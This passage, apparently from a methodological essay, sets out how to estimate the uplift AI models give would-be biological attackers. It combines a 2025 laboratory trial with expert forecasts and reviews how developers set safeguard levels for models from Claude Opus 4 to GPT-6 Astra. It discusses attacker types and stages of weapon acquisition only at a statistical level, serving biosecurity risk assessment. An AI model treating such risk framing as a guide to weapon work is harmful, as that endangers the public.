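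The trial can't establish the second claim, because it had no group working without AI. The low scores limit how large the uplift could have been, since AI can't have added more points than a plan received. But with one nonzero plan among ten, the true share of Beam users who would score above zero could be as high as 45%.

Kimi K3 was a sensible comparison for deciding whether to release Beam. If novices can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding Beam prevents little harm. But if developers can release any model that is about as helpful as the last, total uplift can grow without any trial detecting it. Ten releases that each add 0.3 percentage points would together add three points. A trial with three arms (the internet alone, the best open-weight model and the new model) would measure both the total uplift and how much the new model adds.

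The same reasoning can make safeguards look worthless when they aren't. If two companies have equally capable models, each can correctly calculate that its own safeguard prevents nothing while the other's model is unprotected. If both add safeguards, they prevent harm that neither could have prevented alone. A regulator considering a rule for all companies should therefore compare the models with what would still be available under the rule.

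### Combining an expert estimate with a trial

When the elicited ratio and the trial's ratio differ, a modeller can average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. This works best with the logarithms of the ratios, which put doubling and halving equally far from no effect. In this example, the experts' ratio is 2.25, from the median forecasts of the 2025 trial, and the trial's ratio is 1.42, from the pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues. The trial's 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasts have no published interval for the ratio, so the example assumes a 90% interval from 1 to 5.

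The natural logarithms of the two ratios are 0.81 and 0.35. The modeller then converts each interval into a standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, by dividing the interval's width on the log scale by 3.29 for a 90% interval or 3.92 for a 95% interval. The standard errors are 0.49 for the experts and 0.32 for the trial. Mistaking the trial's 95% interval for a 90% one would make the trial seem less precise than it is.

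Each estimate's weight is one divided by its squared standard error, which gives 4.2 for the experts and 9.6 for the trial, or 30% and 70% of the total. The weighted average of the logarithms is 0.49, or a ratio of 1.63, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 2.77.

The trial tested novices on harmless tasks with AI models that are now more than a year old, but this calculation treats it as if it had measured exactly what the modeller wants to know. A simple adjustment is to reduce the trial's weight. Halving the weight from 9.6 to 4.8, as if the trial had provided half as much information, raises the ratio to 1.76 and widens the interval to 0.91–3.38.

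Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success without AI, and a safeguard removes 80% of the uplift. For each of these ratios, the safeguard would prevent 10 × 0.8 × 0.01 × (ratio − 1) successes a year, leaving out the damage per success.

| Evidence | Uplift ratio | 95% interval | Successes prevented a year | Equivalent to one every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 0.034 | 30 years |
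| Both, trial at full weight | 1.63 | 0.96 to 2.77 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Both, trial at half weight | 1.76 | 0.91 to 3.38 | 0.06 | 16 years |
| Experts alone | 2.25 | 0.86 to 5.87 | 0.10 | 10 years |

There is no formula for the right discount, and giving the trial a quarter of its full weight instead of half would make the combined ratio 1.90. The case for a discount depends on whom the model describes. According to Chan and colleagues, lone attackers mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, and their lack of expertise and practical skill still limits them. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. A trial of novices working alone therefore deserves more weight in a model of lone attackers than in one of organised groups.

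The modeller should also correct for an error whose direction is known, rather than discount the trial. If newer AI models give better advice than those in the trial, the modeller should raise the trial's ratio and widen its interval. Reducing the trial's weight would instead move the answer towards the experts' forecasts. That is hard to defend in this example, because the experts were forecasting the same trial, with the same old models and harmless tasks. In a real case, the modeller should discount the trial for being less relevant only after asking a panel about the actual attackers and the current AI system.

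The forecasts in this example date from before the trial result was known. Estimates from people who have already seen the result partly reflect it, so combining them with the trial would count the result twice.

### Which assumptions drive the result

Using the experts' ratio instead of the trial's triples the benefit, but the baseline can matter far more. Righetti's 90% interval for graduates' laboratory success without AI runs from 0.1% to 4%. With the combined ratio of 1.63, the ends of that interval would give about 0.005 and 0.2 successes prevented a year, a fortyfold difference. The benefit is also proportional to the share of graduates who would try in a given year, and Righetti's range for that share spans a factor of 100. A modeller with a limited budget may therefore learn more from improving the estimates of baseline success and attempts than from settling whether the ratio is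 1.4 or 2.3.

The combined ratio depends heavily on how sure the experts are. If their 90% interval had run from 1.8 to 2.8 instead of from 1 to 5, their estimate would have received 85% of the weight, and the combined ratio would have been 2.1. Overconfident experts can therefore outweigh even a trial given full weight. The method uses their stated range unadjusted, so a modeller should widen it if they or similar experts have been overconfident before.

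The 1.42 estimate is for a typical single task, but the forecasts were about the core sequence of three tasks. The trial's pooled estimate for that sequence, 1.32, is therefore the better match. Using it would lower the combined ratio to 1.54 and the benefit to about 0.043. Both estimates come from a laboratory where people succeeded more often than 1% of the time, so the calculation assumes that AI multiplies small chances by the same factor as larger ones.

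The table also uses the middle value of each estimate, but expected harm depends on the mean. The mean is higher because ratios can be far above the middle value but can't fall below zero. For the combined estimate with the trial at full weight, the mean is about 1.69, and the benefit is 0.055 instead of 0.05. The experts' estimate alone has a wider range, so its mean is about 2.5 and the benefit is 0.12. A safeguard can therefore look more valuable under a vague estimate than under a precise one with the same middle value.

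Finally, the 80% has to come from tests of the safeguard, which seldom measure people's performance. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) compares AI systems' scores on biology questions under different access conditions, but makes no claim about human capability or biological risk. If a filter cuts a system's score from 50% to 10%, it has removed 80% of the score, but it may have removed more or less than 80% of the help a novice would have received. The share also depends on the attacker. Chan and colleagues point out that safeguards on a model are less effective against insiders, who can get around identity checks and monitoring. Measuring the share directly would require a trial that randomly assigns people to the internet alone, the unprotected system or the safeguarded one. If the three groups' success rates were 1%, 3% and 1.5%, the safeguard would have removed 75% of the uplift.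 At rates that low, however, the trial would need thousands of participants to distinguish a 75% reduction in uplift from a 50% reduction.

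## Which source to anchor on when they still disagree

Taking a weighted average of an expert estimate and a trial result still requires someone to decide which to trust more. Some people who work on AI risk would start from the trial, some from experts' judgement, and some from the high end of the range the evidence allows. AI developers have had to make this choice, or find a way around it, before releasing their models.

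### Starting from the trial

A trial measures the effect of AI access, which experts have to infer. The trial's interval comes from its data, whereas an expert's range depends on their own judgment of how much they know, which may be wrong. For the 2025 laboratory trial, the median forecasts implied an uplift of 15 percentage points, but the trial found roughly none.

In an essay for METR, Righetti gives that surprise as one reason the trial was informative, but doesn't think trials should replace other safety tests. Trial results may well be "first among equals", but they can't be the only basis for assessing risk if trials understate what AI can do in the real world.

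The *Principles and Guidelines* paper takes a stricter view of a single trial, treating it as evidence about one combination of people, task and AI system. It recommends that researchers state which other cases they expect the finding to cover. By that standard, the 2025 trial is a good anchor for novices using mid-2025 models, but a much weaker one for a trained biologist using a model from late 2026.

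### Starting from expert judgement

The main argument for anchoring on experts is that trials are slow, so attackers can use newer models by the time researchers publish a result. Righetti also points out that a trial measures the AI system and its users together. Participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. An attacker who starts a year later could have a better model, better tools and more practice, and an expert can allow for all three.

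These are good reasons to adjust a trial's result upward, but they don't show that the experts' estimate was right. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters about the same trial that later produced the result, so the age of the models can't explain the error.

Experts are more useful if the modeller shows them the trial result and asks how the real case would differ. Suppose the modeller starts from the trial's pooled ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, and a panel judges that newer models would raise it by 30% and a more persistent user by another 20%. The adjusted ratio is 1.42 × 1.3 × 1.2, or about 2.2. This is close to the 2.25 implied by the original forecasts, but the modeller can now see which part was measured. A later trial with newer models could test the 30% estimate.

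### Whether novices are the right people to test

Even a large, recent trial of novices may miss the people who matter most, because trained people can get more out of AI and so could become dangerous first. A developer that waits for novices to succeed would then be warned too late. Some past attackers had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior government biodefence researcher.

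Developers' tests partly support this view. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. It also made mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced user by months. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

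One reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists, so a small gain for each novice could add more attackers. Trained people also succeed more often without AI, so AI has less room to multiply their success rate. In RAND's trial of simulated cyber attacks, AI helped novices more than technical participants on the easiest attack.

In Righetti's model of epidemic risk, doubling the laboratory success of biologists with PhDs adds about 0.12 percentage points to the yearly risk. Science graduates' success would have to rise almost fivefold to add as much. This suggests that a modest ratio for a small, skilled group can add more risk than a much higher ratio for a large, unskilled one.

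No published laboratory trial has measured uplift for trained biologists. Righetti expects such trials to be substantially harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at new research is difficult to define, and dual-use work needs more oversight. Until someone runs one, a modeller should use separate anchors for novice and trained attackers. The novice trial can anchor the estimate for novices. For trained people, the modeller has to start from expert judgement and shouldn't apply the novices' near-zero result.

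### Starting from the upper end of the range

Some people would use the upper end of the combined range as the estimate, because a missing safeguard could contribute to an epidemic, while an unneeded one only costs money and blocks some legitimate questions.

The asymmetry is real, but a modeller can allow for it when making the decision, without raising the estimate. In the earlier example, with five attempts a year, $10 billion in harm per success and a safeguard that removes 80% of the uplift, a safeguard costing $100 million a year pays for itself if the uplift difference is more than 0.25 percentage points. It would also break even if there were a one-in-ten chance of a 2.5-point difference and a nine-in-ten chance of no uplift. The modeller can therefore recommend the safeguard and still report that uplift is probably low.

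Using the upper end of each range as the estimate makes the combined figure extreme. If attempts, uplift and damage each have a 5% chance of exceeding the value used, and they are independent, the chance that all three do is one in 8,000. It also distorts comparisons between threats, because the threat with the widest range gets the highest number, and the safeguard budget then goes to the threat people understand least.

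A high estimate of uplift isn't always the cautious choice, either. It helps avoid underestimating the risk that remains after a safeguard, but it also makes the safeguard seem to remove more risk. In the same example, a weak filter that removes only a tenth of the uplift is worth about $105 million a year at the trial's pooled estimate of 2.1 points, but appears to be worth $345 million at the trial's upper limit of 6.9 points.

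The upper end of the estimates is a better guide to when a company should start preparing. Righetti distinguishes when to start developing safeguards from when they have to work reliably. Filters for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waits for a worrying trial result may have to delay a release or go ahead without filters. Using a filter early also lets developers reduce the number of harmless questions it blocks. A plausible high estimate is therefore enough reason to start building, while the expected value is a better basis for deciding whether the finished safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks for users.

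### The levels Anthropic said would matter

In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that a total uplift ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. These thresholds came from its own "threat analysis", so they are a form of expert judgement. Anthropic also said it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

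The company then used similar levels to judge its written-task trial, although it considered such trials much weaker stand-ins for a real attack. Plans scored an average of 25% in the control group, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, which gives the ratios of 1.70 and 2.53 mentioned earlier. Every participant's plan had critical failures.

A ratio of 5 was impossible in this trial because the control group scored 25%, which limited the ratio to 4 even for perfect plans. To reach 2.8, the AI group had to average 70%, seven points more than it did with Opus 4. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If that score had been 35%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have produced a ratio of 1.8, hardly more than Sonnet 4's.

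### The decisions of 2025

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for stronger protection. That was reasonable, given groups of only eight to ten people. Anthropic gives margins of 13 points on both scores. The upper limit for the ratio is roughly 3.6 if those are standard deviations and 4.4 if they are 95% margins, both well above 2.8.

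Besides the trial, biosecurity specialists from Deloitte spent three days questioning Opus 4 and reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. The model scored 0.83 on one long virology task and 0.72 on another. Anthropic treated scores above 0.8 as a sign that a model had reached the dangerous level and scores below 0.5 as a sign that it had not.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include filters that screen questions and answers in real time and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. In its announcement, Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether the model needed these protections. Its policy requires them unless the company has established that a model is far enough below the danger threshold. The accompanying report emphasized that Opus 4 got clearly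 better results than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot found no uplift, but its eight participants were too few to settle the question. In explaining why it takes biological risk seriously, Anthropic admits that its staff debate how large the risk is.

OpenAI made a similar decision without a controlled trial in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having "High" biological capability. OpenAI defines this level as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but that earlier models had already been close to that level and several small improvements could together reach it.

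The evidence combined tests of the AI alone with expert opinion. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on one set of virology questions and scored below the median expert on a test about faulty laboratory protocols. The seven experts gave it an average success rate of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. SecureBio's testers found it better than OpenAI's o3 at tasks that required combining many sources. None of this measures how much more a novice could do with the model than without it.

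Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak as saying that releasing the model without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure it would enable a novice. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence. OpenAI gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same precautionary rating.

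Both companies put the burden of proof on safety, so neither needed a precise uplift estimate. That is a sound way to decide whether to add protection when a mistake could be catastrophic. But being unable to rule out a risk is not a measurement of uplift, so using either decision as evidence of high uplift in a safeguard model overstates what the companies found.

### What developers did in 2026

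In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still used 2.8 as the threshold for ASL-3, but it reported the old Opus 4 trial result instead of rerunning the trial for its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6. It compared models by their scores on automated tests and reserved the more expensive human trials for weaker models that might not need ASL-3. It rated the risk as "very low but not negligible", but acknowledged significant uncertainty about how much its models would help a real attacker over several months.

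By September, Anthropic assumed that Claude Mythos 5.1 was over the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons because it was more capable than earlier models that the company had already treated that way. For new weapons, Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, mainly because expert panels found weak ideas, poor judgement and errors that only a specialist would catch. It still restricted access to some advanced biology. The judgement about new weapons had been harder in June, when Anthropic called it "much less clear" than before and thought that an unprotected Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

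One exercise for Mythos 5.1 tested whether AI could make up for missing expertise. Two teams with plant-disease specialists and three with other biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Neither this exercise nor the similar one with Claude Mythos 5 included a team working without AI.

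Anthropic also wrote in its September card that it may skip human trials for models that don't advance the frontier. In February it had reserved those trials for models behind the frontier. Both policies avoid trials that are unlikely to change a decision, but the unsettled cases had shifted from weaker models that might not need ASL-3 to the strongest models, which might help with new weapons.

A company can save money by assuming that its models are dangerous, but it then has less reason to measure how dangerous they are. People estimating the value of safeguards may therefore get fewer trials of known threats just as the models improve.

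OpenAI's main decision of 2026 concerned cyber attacks. It announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out "Critical" capability, its highest level. It later described GPT-6 Astra in the model's system card as its first model to reach that level. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. A test of the AI alone can check most of that, so a human trial would have added little.

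| Decision | Conclusion | Evidence that carried it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | A written-task trial judged against levels from a threat analysis, automated tests and expert questioning |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High biological capability | Tests of the AI alone and expert ratings |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, known weapons, September 2026 | Assumed to be over the threshold | Greater general capability than earlier models |
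| Claude Mythos 5.1, new weapons, September 2026 | Below the threshold, with extra safeguards | Mainly expert panels |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber attacks, 2026 | Critical capability | Tests of the AI and expert assessments |

None of these decisions rested on the 2025 laboratory trial. Mid-2025 models could still have exceeded Anthropic's safety standard of 2.8, even though the trial's interval for a typical task ended just below it, at a ratio of 2.62. The 2.8 refers to total uplift, and AI might also help with planning. If it raised the chance of a workable plan by only a fifth, the upper limit for the two stages together would be about 3.1.

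### A rule by situation

The right anchor depends on which evidence exists for the attacker and the AI system in the model.

| Situation | Anchor | What adjusts it |
|---|---|---|
| A recent, relevant and well-powered trial | The trial's uplift difference | Expert estimates for the stages that the trial left out |
| A small or outdated trial | The control arm's success rate and the trial's pooled ratio | Expert estimates if the trial is small; checks on newer models if it is outdated |
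| No trial | Expert estimates of success with and without AI | Baselines from similar trials, written-task trials and tests of the AI alone |
| A threat that no trial can ethically test | Expert estimates for each stage, kept as a range | Trials of harmless substitute tasks |

A trial is recent enough if current models do no better than those it tested on the questions that participants asked. It is relevant if the participants, the task and the safeguard settings resemble those in the safeguard model. It has enough power if both ends of its interval lead to the same decision. For the $100 million safeguard that breaks even at 0.25 percentage points, an interval from one to five points is narrow enough, but one from minus one to five is not. When a trial meets all these conditions, experts should use the measured uplift unadjusted and estimate only the rest of the attack, such as the chance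 of obtaining materials.

Biological misuse by novices is in the second row of the table because the 2025 trial was small and the AI models it tested are out of date. The modeller should raise the trial's ratio if newer models no longer give the same bad advice, then combine it with an expert estimate. If a new AI system can complete the whole task alone, as happened with RAND's simulated cyber attacks, only the trial's control arm is still useful.

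No trial covers trained biologists working in a laboratory, so the modeller has to start from expert estimates. The modeller should ask each expert for success rates with and without AI, not just a ratio, because the virologists who forecast the 2025 trial were badly wrong about the baseline. The modeller should also give more weight to people who have forecast similar trials well. Written-task trials can show which stages AI helps with, but their score ratios shouldn't replace the experts' success rates.

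Nobody can ethically test whether AI helps someone release a pathogen or design a worse one, so modellers have to anchor on expert estimates for those stages. Harmless substitute tasks can narrow the range for only some of them. Modellers should check whether the safeguard is worthwhile across the whole range. If it is, even near the bottom, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the safeguard is worthwhile only near the top, someone has to decide how much to spend on protection against an unlikely disaster. Anthropic faced a similar choice over Mythos 5.1's potential to help create new weapons, and added protection although its experts had judged the model to be below the threshold.

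### When to reopen the estimate

An uplift estimate should be relied on only for a limited time. Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about every six months, in addition to the quicker tests that companies run for each release, to check whether those tests still predict how much AI helps people. Waiting for a trial before every release would be impractical, because four frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running.

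The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial later finds more uplift than expected. That holds for a model that people can reach only through the company's servers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, so it needs a stronger case before release. Righetti also makes an exception for cases where a few months of higher risk would be intolerable.

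Some events should prompt a review of the estimate before the six months are up. A new model might answer questions that the trial's participants could not, or an open-weight model might catch up with the protected one. In the February report, Anthropic lists changes that would affect its analysis, including changes in the number of potential attackers, the complexity of making a weapon, and how long someone needs access to a model before it helps. The company expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If a single session were enough, a safeguard that sometimes fails for a day would remove less risk than the company assumes.

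### How to test again

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, and argues that the main shortage is of people who can run such trials. Running two trials a year would require at least two teams, unless later trials are much quicker than the first.

A better trial also needs more participants, about 440 per arm to detect a doubling of the odds. The *Principles and Guidelines* paper calls for a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05, which would raise the number to about 700 per arm. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, the trial with 440 per arm would cost about $11 million. Righetti reports that most costs are fixed, so it should cost less.

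Testing several models in one trial would require fewer participants, because the AI arms can share one control arm. Three models would need four groups instead of the six needed for separate trials. With 440 people in each group, that saves 880 participants.

For trained biologists, a crossover trial may be more practical. Each person does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and half start with AI. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation between, say, a new graduate and a senior virologist. If lasting differences between people account for half of the variation in results, a crossover trial needs a quarter as many participants as a trial with separate arms. The main risks are that the tasks differ in difficulty, or that people learn something from AI in the first task that helps in the second.

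Before each trial, organisers should register forecasts from the experts whose judgement modellers may need later. Each expert should predict the success rates in both arms, so that organisers can score the baseline and the uplift separately. At two trials a year, a panel would have a record of four results after two years, which is few but better than the single laboratory result available now. Developers could also state beforehand which results would lead them to strengthen or relax a safeguard, which would make it harder to explain away an inconvenient finding.

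The control arm may become the hardest part of a trial to run. In its second experiment with software developers, METR found that some were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks that are hardest without AI, an analysis of finished work will understate uplift.

METR's pilot of November 2026 assigned people to different AI models. This design gives nobody a reason to refuse or cheat to keep using AI, but it measures only how much better one model is than another. To estimate total uplift, a modeller has to combine the result with an older trial that had a control arm. If the old model multiplied success by 1.42 and the new model multiplies it by another 1.5, the total is about 2.1. Each added trial increases the uncertainty. If both trials were as imprecise as the pooled result from 2025, the interval for the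 total would run from about 0.9 to 5.2.

The link also works only if the old model is still available for comparison. Companies retire their models, so trial organisers should include an open-weight model, which they can keep.
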